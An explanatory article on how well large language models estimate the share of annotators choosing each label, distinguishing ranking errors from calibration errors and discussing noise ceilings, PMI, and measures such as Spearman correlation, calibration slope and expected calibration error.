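# Eliciting label probabilities from large language models: telling ranking errors from calibration errors

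## What label probabilities are and what a model can get wrong about them

A label probability is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator, shown a certain text, gives it a certain label. Annotators sort texts into categories for a dataset, for example by marking a comment as angry or amused, or by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers train and test language-processing systems on these datasets. They have usually kept only the label with the most votes for each text, whereas label probabilities preserve how the votes were split.

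Large language models can estimate that split cheaply. A researcher can ask a model how many raters in a hundred would call a comment sad, and how often raters choose "sad" across the whole dataset. Where people have already voted, the researcher can compare the model's numbers with the votes.

### Why people label the same text differently

In one widely used dataset, a speaker complains that a place, perhaps a stadium, is not large enough, and adds that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Three of five annotators decided it follows that the place doesn't hold many people, and two decided that the speaker's words contradict this. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, attribute the split to the word "many", because 40,000 is a lot of people in one spot but perhaps not a lot for a stadium. They trace other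 splits to gaps in the guidelines, which do not, for instance, tell annotators at what point in time to judge a statement. Annotators' habits also affect the labels: when the words "said the report" were added to a sentence about empty hospital beds, 97 of 100 people accepted that the new sentence followed from the original, which mentions no report.

Some disagreement between annotators is error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a measurement and separates the ambiguity of the item from stable differences between annotators and from momentary slips. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is ambiguous to any reader. An annotator without medical training may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time, which is a stable difference. A tired annotator may accept a claim about Venus in one session and reject it in the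 next, which is a slip. Such slips are common. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objected to treating all disagreement between annotators as noise, since a text can have several plausible readings. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate valid variation from error. Their annotators explained each label they gave and later judged whether the explanations were valid, which took 7,732 judgements for 500 items. Few datasets include such judgements, so a vote share normally reflects both valid variation and error.

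One reason to estimate the share of annotators who choose each label, and not just the winning label, is that the winner can depend on which annotators happened to vote. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new votes on each of several thousand items. For one item, annotators judged whether a description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones implies that she is listening to music. Three of the original five said that it does, but 93 of the new hundred said that the description neither implies nor contradicts this. Another item, about a person gliding with a parachute, split the new hundred exactly in half, so any single label would misreport half of the annotators.

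A single label also makes a model's mistakes hard to interpret. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders and found that their disagreements were concentrated in texts on which the coders also disagreed with each other. A model that differs from one coder on such a text may well agree with another. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) found that a model's full list of probabilities was closer to the human votes than its top-ranked label alone, in all six combinations of dataset and model that they checked.

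Jiang and de Marneffe criticize the vote share as a target because the same split can mean different things for different items, and because many uses need a yes or a no in the end. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues for using the whole human distribution but acknowledges that a single distribution may hide groups of annotators who vote in different ways. These objections limit what one can conclude from a label probability, but it is still well defined as the share of people from a given pool who would give a text that label, including those who would do so by mistake. It does not measure whether the label is right.

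### Conditional probability, base rate and PMI

Much of the evidence on how well language models estimate these quantities comes from *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026). Its first example is a word-association task, in which people see a cue word and write down the first word that comes to mind. The cue serves as the text and the response as the label.

The conditional probability, P(y|x), is the share of annotators who give label y to text x. For the cue SHOVE, 94% of participants answered PUSH, so P(PUSH|SHOVE) is 0.94. The base rate, or marginal probability, P(y), is how often annotators give label y across the whole dataset. PUSH makes up 0.05% of responses to all cues, so P(PUSH) is 0.0005.

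Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the two:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y|x) − log P(y)

PUSH is 1,880 times as common after SHOVE as it is among responses in general (0.94 / 0.0005). The PMI is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 7.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A PMI of zero means the label is as likely for this text as it is overall, and a negative PMI means it is less likely. For example, a label with a base rate of 0.2 that gets one vote in a hundred on some text has a PMI of about −3.

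PMI thus measures how strongly a text and a label are associated, after adjusting for how common the label is overall. An error in either the label's probability given the text or its base rate carries over into PMI. The base rate is the odder of the two to ask a model about, because it depends on the dataset rather than on the language as a whole. For example, how often people say "push" in conversation may differ from how often it appears in a word-association experiment.

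### The three datasets

Woodrow and Piech took their human figures from three public datasets, which differ most visibly in the number of labels.

| Dataset | Example | Conditional probability | Base rate | PMI (nats) | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | SHOVE → PUSH | 0.94 | 0.0005 | 7.54 | 10,469 |
| ChaosNLI | First sentence: a boy wades through water; second sentence: he walks on top of it → contradiction | 0.92 | 0.199 | 1.53 | 3 |
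| GoEmotions | "That game hurt." → sadness | 0.40 | 0.033 | 2.51 | 28 |

The word associations, called Words in the study, come from psychology. In *The University of South Florida Word Association, Rhyme and Word Fragment Norms*, Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber describe how more than 6,000 people responded to 5,019 cues, starting in 1973. They report that the share of people giving each response is reproducible, so if 43% of one group answer READ to BOOK, the share in a similar group of the same size will probably be close to 43%. The share may differ in another population, so a label probability always refers to some pool of people, even when the pool isn't named. Florida students, for example, most often answered APPLE with "red" and "orange" and seldom with "tree" or "pie", which Nelson and colleagues attribute to how few apple trees grow there.

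ChaosNLI is Nie and colleagues' collection of 100 votes per item. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the three-label part, Nie and colleagues picked items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so that part has far more divided cases than an ordinary sample would.

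For GoEmotions, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had raters mark some 58,000 Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Raters could choose several, so the conditional probabilities for one comment can sum to more than 1. The 0.40 for sadness in the table means that two of five raters chose it, which makes it a much rougher estimate than one based on a hundred votes. The base rates vary widely, with admiration 30 times as frequent as grief.

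### Ranking errors and calibration errors

A model's estimates of label probabilities can be in the wrong order, or individual estimates can be too high or too low. Four invented text–label pairs, A to D, and two invented models illustrate the difference.

| Pair | Human share | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

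Model 1 puts the pairs in perfect order but doubles every figure. This is a calibration error, meaning that the estimates are systematically too high, too low, too spread out or too compressed, and a rescaling that keeps their order could correct them. Here, halving every estimate would work, but finding that factor requires human votes on at least some pairs.

Model 2 gives the same four numbers as the humans, so its average and range are right, but it assigns them to the wrong pairs. This is a ranking error, and no order-preserving rescaling can fix it. The human share for A is four times the share for C, but Model 2 puts C above A, and any such rescaling leaves C at or above A. The rescaling with the lowest squared error gives all four pairs the average value, 0.1875. This reduces the overall error, but the estimates no longer distinguish one pair from another.

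Real estimates usually show some of both errors. With PMI, a calibration error can also cause a ranking error, because PMI is the difference between two logarithms. If a model doubles every conditional probability, each PMI rises by the same 0.69 nats and the order stays the same. Other distortions can change the order. Suppose one pair has a conditional probability of 0.40 and a base rate of 0.10, and another has 0.04 and 0.005. Their PMIs are 1.4 and 2.1, so the rarer label is more informative. Suppose a model gets both base rates right but spreads the conditional probabilities too far apart, reporting 0.16 instead of 0.40 and 0.0016 instead of 0.04. The conditional probabilities are still in the right order, but the PMIs become 0.5 and −1.1, which reverses theirs. Rescaling the conditional probabilities would remove this ranking error. To interpret a reported ranking error, we therefore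 need to know which quantity was ranked.

### A label probability is not confidence in an answer

In much of the research on probabilities that language models put into words, the model answers a question and then states how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers check these probabilities against the rate of correct answers, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Woodrow and Piech instead ask for the likely behaviour of other people, using prompts that refer to a randomly chosen rater or a study participant. The parachute item above has an even split, so the right estimate for "entailment" is 0.5, however sure a model may be of its own reading.

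The share of people who choose an answer can also differ from the probability that the answer is correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives a made-up example in which 80% of annotators pick the same option on each of 20 questions, but that option is correct for only 15 of them, or 75%. The share can also be lower than the probability. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that if more than half of the judges are right and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows. The share of judges who choose the majority answer stays the same, at 60% for example.

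A model's uncertainty only partly shows how much people disagree. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, reports human disagreement that was not reflected in a model's confidence in a single answer but was reflected in the spread of its answers to several sub-questions. Even if a model's uncertainty matches the amount of human disagreement, its label probabilities can still be wrong. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a text that 20% of people label positive and for which a model predicts 80%. The two figures have the same variance but favor opposite labels.

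### The PromptNCE study

Woodrow and Piech tested whether a language model can estimate PMI from prompts alone, without the training on task data that the usual estimators need. They were interested in settings with too few labels to estimate probabilities by counting, but used the three datasets because the true values are known there. They wrote several kinds of prompt, most of which ask for the conditional probability and the base rate separately, so that one can compare both, and the resulting PMI, with their human counterparts.

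They tested on 500 text–label pairs from each of the three datasets, all in English, and kept another 200 from each for developing the prompts. They ran every method on two commercial models, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Newer models have since superseded both; Wang and Li, for example, used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The scores therefore go out of date faster than the comparison between prompts, though that comparison may also change with newer models.

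In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Woodrow and Piech called ranking errors the primary bottleneck. They later revised this claim to give calibration and base rates a larger role.

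## Building the human distribution that estimates are scored against

The human vote shares that Woodrow and Piech use as the truth are also estimates, some based on only three people's votes. A model can score badly because of its own mistakes, chance in the votes, or slight differences between the questions the people and the model answered.

### From votes to probabilities

The first step is to choose the raters and the question they will answer. For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues asked 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, which emotions the writer of a comment was expressing. The raters did not see who wrote the comment or which forum it came from. They saw people's names in the comments, but the published dataset replaces these with a placeholder, so a model given the published text has slightly less information than the raters had. For the word associations, Nelson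 and colleagues asked for the first word that was "meaningfully related or strongly associated" with the cue.

The prompts in Woodrow and Piech's appendix describe these tasks but don't mention India or Florida. The omission may matter for the word associations, since Nelson and colleagues found substantial differences between their figures and those in a British collection.

The next step is to count the responses. This is simple with a fixed list of labels, but free responses require deciding which answers count as the same. Nelson and colleagues corrected spelling and usually merged variants of a word into the most common form, so they counted the few MEN responses to WOMAN as MAN. Dividing each count by the number of participants gives the conditional probability. For example, 17 of 143 participants answered ABILITY with CAPABILITY, a probability of 0.119.

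The base rate pools the votes on all texts, so chance in individual votes affects it much less, but it depends on which texts are in the dataset. Nelson and colleagues chose many cues for their memory experiments and some, they admit, on a whim. Over 5,019 cues, a base rate of 0.0005 for PUSH is equivalent to all the responses to about 2.5 cues, and SHOVE alone supplies the equivalent of 0.94 cues. Without SHOVE, the base rate of PUSH would be more than a third lower. Demszky and colleagues used a preliminary model to thin out comments with common emotions, so their base rates describe the thinned sample and not Reddit as a whole.

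The last step is to select text–label pairs for the test. Each text has from 3 possible pairs in ChaosNLI to more than 10,000 in Words, so the choice of pairs strongly affects how hard the test is. Woodrow and Piech do not explain in the paper how they drew their 500 pairs from each dataset.

### Sampling noise in a vote share

Suppose a share p of the whole population would give a text a certain label, and a researcher asks n people chosen at random. The share in the sample will typically miss p by about one standard error:

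standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to the three datasets for two true shares. Its last column gives the probability that a label with a true share of 0.05 receives no votes.

| Dataset | Raters per text | Standard error at 0.40 | Standard error at 0.05 | Chance of no votes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, most comments | 3 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 86% |
| GoEmotions, no early agreement | 5 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 77% |
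| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| Words | 149 on average | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05% |

Demszky and colleagues gave each comment to three raters and added two more only if no two of the three had chosen the same emotion. A label on a five-rater comment can therefore have at most one vote from the first three raters and at most three in total. The only possible non-zero shares in the dataset are 0.20, 0.33, 0.40, 0.60, 0.67 and 1. In "That game hurt.", sadness received two votes out of five, and a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.12 to 0.77.

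Even with 149 people, the noise in a small vote share is large relative to the share itself. PMI is sensitive to this relative error because it uses logarithms. Going from two votes to three out of 149 changes the probability by only 0.007 but changes PMI by 0.41 nats.

GoEmotions is typical in having so few raters. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) note that most language datasets have three to five annotations per item, and they found no hate-speech dataset with more than five. To work around this, they trained a separate small model to imitate each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 texts, then combined the models' predictions. The resulting distribution is fuller, but it consists of predicted votes.

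Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measure a model panel's error by the number of random human votes that would have the same expected error. A distribution based on m votes has an expected squared error of J/m, where J is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of people choosing each label, averaged over items. For an item that splits people 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, J is 0.54, so three votes have an expected squared error of 0.18. Li and colleagues asked 32 language models for one label each and averaged the answers. On three ChaosNLI tasks, the result was about as far from the human distribution as a sample of 2.3 to 3.75 human votes would be. If such a panel did equally well on GoEmotions, the three to five human votes used to judge it would be only slightly more accurate than the panel.

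### The ceiling that noise sets on a correlation

Noise in the human shares lowers the correlation between those shares and a model's estimates, however good the estimates are. Let T be the true share for a pair, E the chance error, S = T + E the observed share, and M the model's estimate. Chance errors average out to zero at every true share, so the variances add up:

Var(S) = Var(T) + Var(E)

The reliability R is the part of the observed variance that reflects real differences between pairs, R = Var(T) / Var(S). If the chance errors are unrelated to the model's estimates, M has the same covariance with S as with T. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

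corr(M, S) = corr(M, T) × √R

The correlation with the true shares cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed √R. With a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.71, and an observed correlation of 0.33 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 (0.33 / √0.5) with the true shares. The formula is exact for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation but only approximate for the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, because the ranks of noisy shares are not the true ranks plus independent errors.

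The ceiling depends heavily on the number of raters. For a set of pairs whose true shares average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, three raters give a reliability of 0.38 and a ceiling of 0.61. Five raters give 0.50 and 0.71, and a hundred give 0.95 and 0.98. Testing more pairs makes the observed correlation more precise but does not raise the ceiling.

The most direct way to measure reliability is to have two separate groups of raters label the same texts and correlate their shares. Demszky and colleagues did something similar by correlating each rater's judgements with the average of the other raters' judgements. Agreement was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement, and lowest for grief and nervousness. These correlations cover all the comments a rater saw, including the many on which nobody chose the emotion, so they do not give the reliability for a selected set of pairs.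 Demszky and colleagues released every rater's judgements, so one could calculate reliability for the pairs tested.

Votes can mislead through systematic mistakes as well as chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) studies annotators who make such mistakes about a true yes-or-no label. Suppose annotators say yes to 80% of the texts where yes is correct and to 10% of the others. If yes is correct for half of the texts, they will say yes to 45% of all the texts. A model that predicts 50% matches the true rate but is five points above the annotators' rate. Hanada and Futami show that using more texts, averaging the votes or taking the majority does not generally remove this bias. They treat the 45% as an error to correct, but it is the right answer for a label probability because the annotators' habits are part of what the model has to predict.

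### Labels that nobody chose

PMI requires the logarithm of the conditional probability, which is undefined when that probability is zero. Researchers must therefore leave out pairs with no votes or replace the zeros with small positive numbers (smoothing). Khurana and colleagues had at most five votes per text in their first experiments, and used the softmax function, which gives even unchosen labels some probability.

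With few raters, the result depends heavily on the smoothing method. Suppose none of three raters chose a label. Adding half a vote for it and half a vote against gives a share of 0.125, while adding a tenth of a vote each way gives 0.031. The PMI differs by 1.4 nats.

Leaving out the zeros distorts the remaining shares. A label with a true share of 0.05 gets at least one vote from three raters only 14% of the time, and whenever it does, its recorded share is at least 0.33. A model that correctly estimates 0.05 then seems too low by a factor of almost seven. The word associations have a milder form of this problem, since the main tables list only responses that at least two participants gave. When Nelson and colleagues retested hundreds of cues, the responses that only one participant gave were completely different each time.

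Leaving out the zeros also narrows the range of shares, which lowers correlations. Most of the 28 emotions clearly don't fit a given comment, and a model gets credit for recognizing this only if the test includes such pairs. Without them, it has to rank labels that all seemed plausible to someone. If the model's errors stay the same size and the relation is linear, a correlation r over the full range becomes

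r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the human values in the narrower set divided by that in the full set. Halving the standard deviation turns a correlation of 0.80 into 0.55, although the model is no less accurate than before.

Woodrow and Piech's figures suggest that the shares in their GoEmotions pairs have a narrow range. The logarithms of the shares have a variance of 0.285, or a typical deviation by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.123 and a factor of 4.3 for ChaosNLI. The narrow range is consistent with a set in which every pair has at least one vote.

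### One label or several

GoEmotions raters could choose several emotions, so one of Woodrow and Piech's prompts for this dataset describes raters who select all that apply. Their closed-set prompt, which makes the model divide all probability among a list of labels, instead describes a rater who picks exactly one.

This mismatch can make a perfect model appear to rank pairs wrongly. GoEmotions includes the comment "OMG, yep!!! That is the final answer. Thank you so much!", labelled with gratitude and approval. If all three raters chose gratitude and two of them also chose approval, the shares are 1 and 0.67. A model whose answers must sum to 1 can keep these proportions only by answering 0.60 and 0.40. If two raters chose sadness for another comment and the third chose neutral, the model correctly answers 0.67 for sadness. The model then ranks sadness on the second comment (0.67) above gratitude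 on the first (0.60), even though the human share is higher for gratitude (1) than for sadness (0.67).

The effect is probably limited, since Demszky and colleagues report a single label for 83% of comments. It could still affect comparisons between prompts on this dataset, because the prompts don't all describe the same task.

### Test data the models may have seen

All three datasets had been public for years when OpenAI and Anthropic released the two models in 2025, so the training data may have included them. Such contamination would normally raise a model's score, so it is unlikely to explain low correlations but may have inflated high ones. It may also distort comparisons between datasets if a model has seen some more often than others.

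Contamination would also invalidate the noise ceiling. The derivation assumes that the model's estimates are unrelated to the chance errors in the votes. A model that had memorized the votes would reproduce those errors, and its correlation could exceed √R. Collecting votes on new texts after the model's training would avoid the problem.

### How much of the low GoEmotions score is due to the model

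With Claude Sonnet 4 and the study's main prompt, the Spearman correlation between estimated and human conditional probabilities was 0.83 on ChaosNLI, 0.50 on Words and 0.33 on GoEmotions. Sampling noise could explain the whole gap between the GoEmotions result and a perfect correlation only if the reliability of the human probabilities were 0.11, the square of 0.33.

The reliability is probably higher than that. Suppose every GoEmotions pair had the same true share of 0.4 and the test included only pairs with at least one vote. Chance alone would then give the log shares a variance of about 0.16 with three raters, and about the same with five. The actual variance is 0.285, so chance may account for roughly half of it. A reliability of about 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess, which would put the model's correlation with the true shares at about 0.47. The model would still make many ranking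 errors among the labels that at least one rater chose.

The narrow range explains much of the difference from ChaosNLI. If the model's errors on GoEmotions were the same size as on ChaosNLI, the range formula would lower the correlation from 0.83 to 0.48. If half the variance in the GoEmotions shares is also noise, the expected correlation falls to about 0.25. The observed 0.33 lies between these figures. This rough calculation applies formulas for Pearson correlations to ranks, but it means the low score is not good evidence that the model estimates emotion labels less accurately than inference labels.

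Comparing prompts on the same pairs is more informative, because noise lowers all their correlations by about the same factor. With the same model, a direct prompt, which asks for the probability of one label without listing alternatives, reached a correlation of 0.23 on GoEmotions. The main prompt did better, and noise in the votes does not explain the difference.

Noise explains less of the shortfall on Words. The log shares have a variance of 0.867, and chance would contribute about 0.13 of that if the shares were near 5%, or 0.33 if they were near 2%. Correcting for this raises the 0.50 to between 0.54 and 0.63. The shares again span a narrower range than on ChaosNLI, but with about 149 people per cue, most of the remaining disagreement must come from the model or from differences between its task and the one people were given.

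## Measuring rank correlation and calibration slope

The correlations of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.33 above depend only on the order of a model's estimates. Woodrow and Piech also report a calibration slope, which measures the scale of the estimates relative to that of the human shares. The slope also depends on the order, so the correlation and the slope are not separate measures of ranking errors and calibration errors.

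### Spearman correlation

To calculate a Spearman correlation, rank the text–label pairs by human share, rank them again by the model's estimate, and compare the two ranks of each pair. If no two values are equal,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. The table works through five invented pairs.

| Pair | Human share | Rank | Estimate | Rank | d² |
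|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.30 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.05 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. A perfect order would give 1 and a fully reversed order −1.

Squaring the estimates gives 0.81, 0.09, 0.25, 0.0025 and 0.04. Their order is unchanged, so ρ is still 0.80. Any strictly increasing rescaling, such as halving the estimates or taking their logarithms, also leaves ρ unchanged, because a larger estimate always gives a larger result. Spearman correlation therefore cannot detect a calibration error in the quantity it ranks. Rounding can change ρ because it is not strictly increasing and can make two different estimates equal.

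The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For the five pairs it is 0.88, and squaring the estimates lowers it to 0.85. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, where tied values each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Ties are common in GoEmotions because each comment has only three to five raters, so only a few different shares are possible. If half of the pairs had the same human share and the rest all differed, a model that gave every pair a different estimate could reach a Spearman correlation of at most 0.94, even if it never ranked a lower share above a higher one.

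### Ranking within a text and across texts

Woodrow and Piech chose a ranking measure because they think PMI is most naturally used to select the label with the highest PMI for a given text. But they compute their correlations by ranking pairs from different texts together. Ranking across texts and selecting within each text can give conflicting results, as in this invented example with two ChaosNLI-style items.

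| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1, human share | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Text 1, estimate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Text 2, human share | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Text 2, estimate | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The estimates rank the labels perfectly within each text. Across all six pairs, however, ρ is only 0.49, because the estimates are too even for the first text and too lopsided for the second. A researcher could therefore use them to find the most likely label for each text, but would pick the wrong text as the one more people would call neutral.

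A separate order-preserving rescaling for each text could correct these estimates, but no single order-preserving rescaling could correct them all. The estimates therefore contain only calibration errors within each text, but they also contain ranking errors when the texts are pooled.

Pooling probably matters most on Words. With 500 pairs drawn at random from more than 5,000 cues, nearly all the comparisons would be between responses to different cues. A low correlation would be weak evidence about whether a model can rank the responses to one cue. To measure that directly, one can calculate ρ for each cue and average the results, or count how often the model puts two responses to the same cue in the right order.

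With three labels, ρ for a single text can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, but averaging over hundreds of texts gives a finer measure. Base rates on ChaosNLI can't be averaged this way, because the whole dataset has only three of them. A model that guessed their order at random would get a perfect correlation one time in six and at least 0.5 half of the time. Repeating the three numbers across 500 pairs adds no information. Woodrow and Piech call the ranking of base rates ill-defined and leave it out. Comparing each of the three estimated base rates with its true value is more useful.

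### The calibration slope and intercept

To find the calibration slope, fit a straight line that predicts the human share T from the estimate M:

T ≈ a + bM

The slope is b and the intercept is a. The line with the smallest squared errors has

b = Cov(M, T) / Var(M)

a = mean(T) − b × mean(M)

Let s_T and s_M be the standard deviations, or spreads, of the human shares and the estimates. The Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads, so the covariance equals r × s_M × s_T. Dividing by the variance of the estimates, s_M², gives

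b = r × (s_T / s_M)

For the five pairs above, r is 0.88, and the spread is 0.20 for the human shares and 0.29 for the estimates. The slope is 0.60 and the intercept is 0.06, so the fitted line lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.60 and raises one of 0.05 to 0.09.

Perfectly calibrated estimates have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Medical statisticians use the slope to check risk predictions. In *Comparing predictions among competing risks models with rare events*, a study of kidney disease, a slope below 1 means a model underestimates risk for low-risk patients and overestimates it for high-risk patients. A slope above 1 means the estimates are too close together.

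The intercept is harder to interpret, because it is the predicted share for an estimate of zero and changes with the slope. The average difference between estimates and shares is clearer. In the example, the estimates average 0.39 and the shares 0.29, so the estimates are 0.10 too high on average. Adding the same amount to every estimate would change this difference and the intercept, but not the slope or either correlation.

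Researchers often fit the line to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) applied this method to people. Three hundred novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. Their slopes averaged about 0.3, so their judgements were much too close to 0 and 1. One group then practised with an image classifier that gave cautious probabilities, and in a later test without it, their slope was 0.55. They had mainly learned to give less extreme probabilities, since their ability to tell cancerous cells from non-cancerous ones did not improve credibly more than in the other groups.

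### Why the slope also depends on ranking

Suppose the human shares and a model's estimates have the same average and the same spread of 0.2, and the Pearson correlation is 0.35. The slope is then

0.35 × (0.2 / 0.2) = 0.35

The slope is low because the estimates are only weakly related to the human shares. When a model gives an unusually high estimate, the true share is usually much closer to the average. The low slope does not reflect a difference in scale, since the estimates vary exactly as much as the shares do.

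Now shrink the estimates by moving each one 65% of the way towards the average. Their spread falls to 0.07, and the slope becomes

0.35 × (0.2 / 0.07) = 1

The slope is now ideal, but the order of the estimates has not changed. Because r is still 0.35, the estimates still account for only 12% of the variance in the human shares (0.35²).

Shrinking the estimates reduces their root mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.19. This measures the typical size of an error, giving large misses extra weight. Giving every pair the average share would result in an error of 0.20, so the original estimates were worse than a constant and the shrunken ones are only slightly better.

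A slope below 1 therefore means that the estimates are too spread out for how well they track the human shares. They may still be no more spread out than the shares themselves, and better ordering might help more than rescaling. The slope can be 1 even when the estimates carry almost no information, provided that they vary little enough.

The calibration slope is easy to over-interpret. In *Use and Misuse of the Calibration Slope* (2020), a conference abstract, Stevens and Poppe reviewed 33 papers that tested medical prediction models and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration. They recommend distinguishing bias, spread and ordering. For label probabilities, one could report the average difference between estimates and shares, the ratio of their spreads, and their correlation. The last two together determine the slope, but one cannot recover either of them from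 the slope alone.

### Reading the slopes in the PromptNCE study

Probabilities can have a nearly ideal calibration slope but a low rank correlation. Using GoEmotions, Woodrow and Piech gave GPT-5.2 a list of candidate emotions plus an OTHER option for the combined probability of all unlisted labels. The conditional probabilities had a slope of 0.95, close to the ideal of 1, but a rank correlation of only 0.34.

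The meaning of the 0.95 depends on how Woodrow and Piech fitted the line. They do not specify whether they predicted human shares from estimates or estimates from human shares, or whether they used raw probabilities, logarithms or log-odds.

Swapping the variables turns the ratio of spreads upside down. A line that predicts estimates from human shares has the slope

b′ = r × (s_M / s_T)

The Pearson correlation for this result is not published, but the rank correlation of 0.34 can serve as a rough substitute. If 0.95 is the standard slope, the estimates are about a third as spread out as the human shares (0.34 / 0.95 = 0.36), which is about right for estimates that track the shares so weakly. If 0.95 is the reversed slope, the estimates are almost three times as spread out as the shares (0.95 / 0.34 = 2.8). The standard slope would then be about 0.12, so the estimates would need to shrink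 to about an eighth of their spread.

Noise in the votes that is unrelated to the estimates lowers the reversed slope, because it adds to the variance of the human shares. It does not bias the standard slope on raw probabilities, because it changes neither the variance of the estimates nor their covariance with the human shares.

The choice of scale can matter just as much. Model 1 in the first section doubled every human share. With raw probabilities, its standard slope is 0.5. With logarithms, the slope is 1, because doubling adds the same amount to every logarithm, and the error appears only in the intercept. With log-odds, the slope is 0.70.

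Other figures in the study make it unlikely that 0.95 is a standard slope on logarithms. Ranking the GoEmotions pairs by their true base rates alone gives a correlation of 0.77 with the true PMI, since rare labels tend to have a high PMI. If 0.95 were such a slope, GPT-5.2's log estimates would have a spread of only about 0.2, compared with 0.88 for the log base rates. Combining the estimates with the true base rates would then hardly change the ranking, and the correlation would stay fairly close to 0.77. But the combination reaches only 0.49, so the log estimates must vary considerably more.

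The 0.95 could still plausibly be either a standard slope on raw probabilities, which would mean that the spread of GPT-5.2's estimates is about right, or a reversed slope on logarithms, which would mean that the spread is much too wide. It is therefore not good evidence that the estimates are well calibrated. The rank correlation does not have this problem, because it is the same whichever variable comes first and whichever of the three scales one uses.

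### What other measures detect

Several other common measures combine the two kinds of error or detect one of them only in part.

| Measure | Does it detect ranking errors? | Does it detect calibration errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | Yes | No |
| Calibration slope | Mixed with errors of spread | Errors of spread, but not a constant shift |
| Average difference | No | Only if the estimates are too high or too low overall |
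| Expected calibration error | Only if the bins separate the misordered pairs | Yes, on average within each bin |
| Squared error or Brier score | Yes, mixed with calibration errors | Yes, mixed with ranking errors |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Yes, within a text, mixed with calibration errors | Yes, within a text, mixed with ranking errors |
| AUROC | Only between pairs on opposite sides of a threshold | No |

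**Expected calibration error** groups estimates of similar size into bins, measures the gap between the average estimate and the average outcome in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each gap by the number of estimates in its bin. The average outcome is the rate of correct answers when the estimates are confidence in an answer, and the average share of people who chose the label when they are label probabilities.

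The error depends on the choice of bins. Model 2 in the first section gave estimates of 0.10, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.20 for human shares of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. If all four pairs are in one bin, the average estimate and the average share are both 0.1875, so the error is zero. If estimates below 0.15 are in one bin and the rest are in another, the error is 0.225.

A model can also get a perfect score by giving every case the average, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Similarly, when they trained a small model with a reward for well-calibrated confidence, its expected calibration error fell, but it became no better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

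Bins are unnecessary when a dataset has many votes per text. In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) compared each estimated probability directly with the human share on ChaosNLI and averaged the absolute differences. They call this average a calibration error, but ranking errors affect it too, so a large value does not show that rescaling would help. The average would be 0.19 for Model 1, whose order is perfect, and 0.225 for Model 2, whose scale is right.

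**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between an estimated probability and what happened, coded as 1 or 0. For label probabilities, each vote for or against a label can serve as an outcome. If a share t of people choose the label, an estimate m has an expected score of

(m − t)² + t(1 − t)

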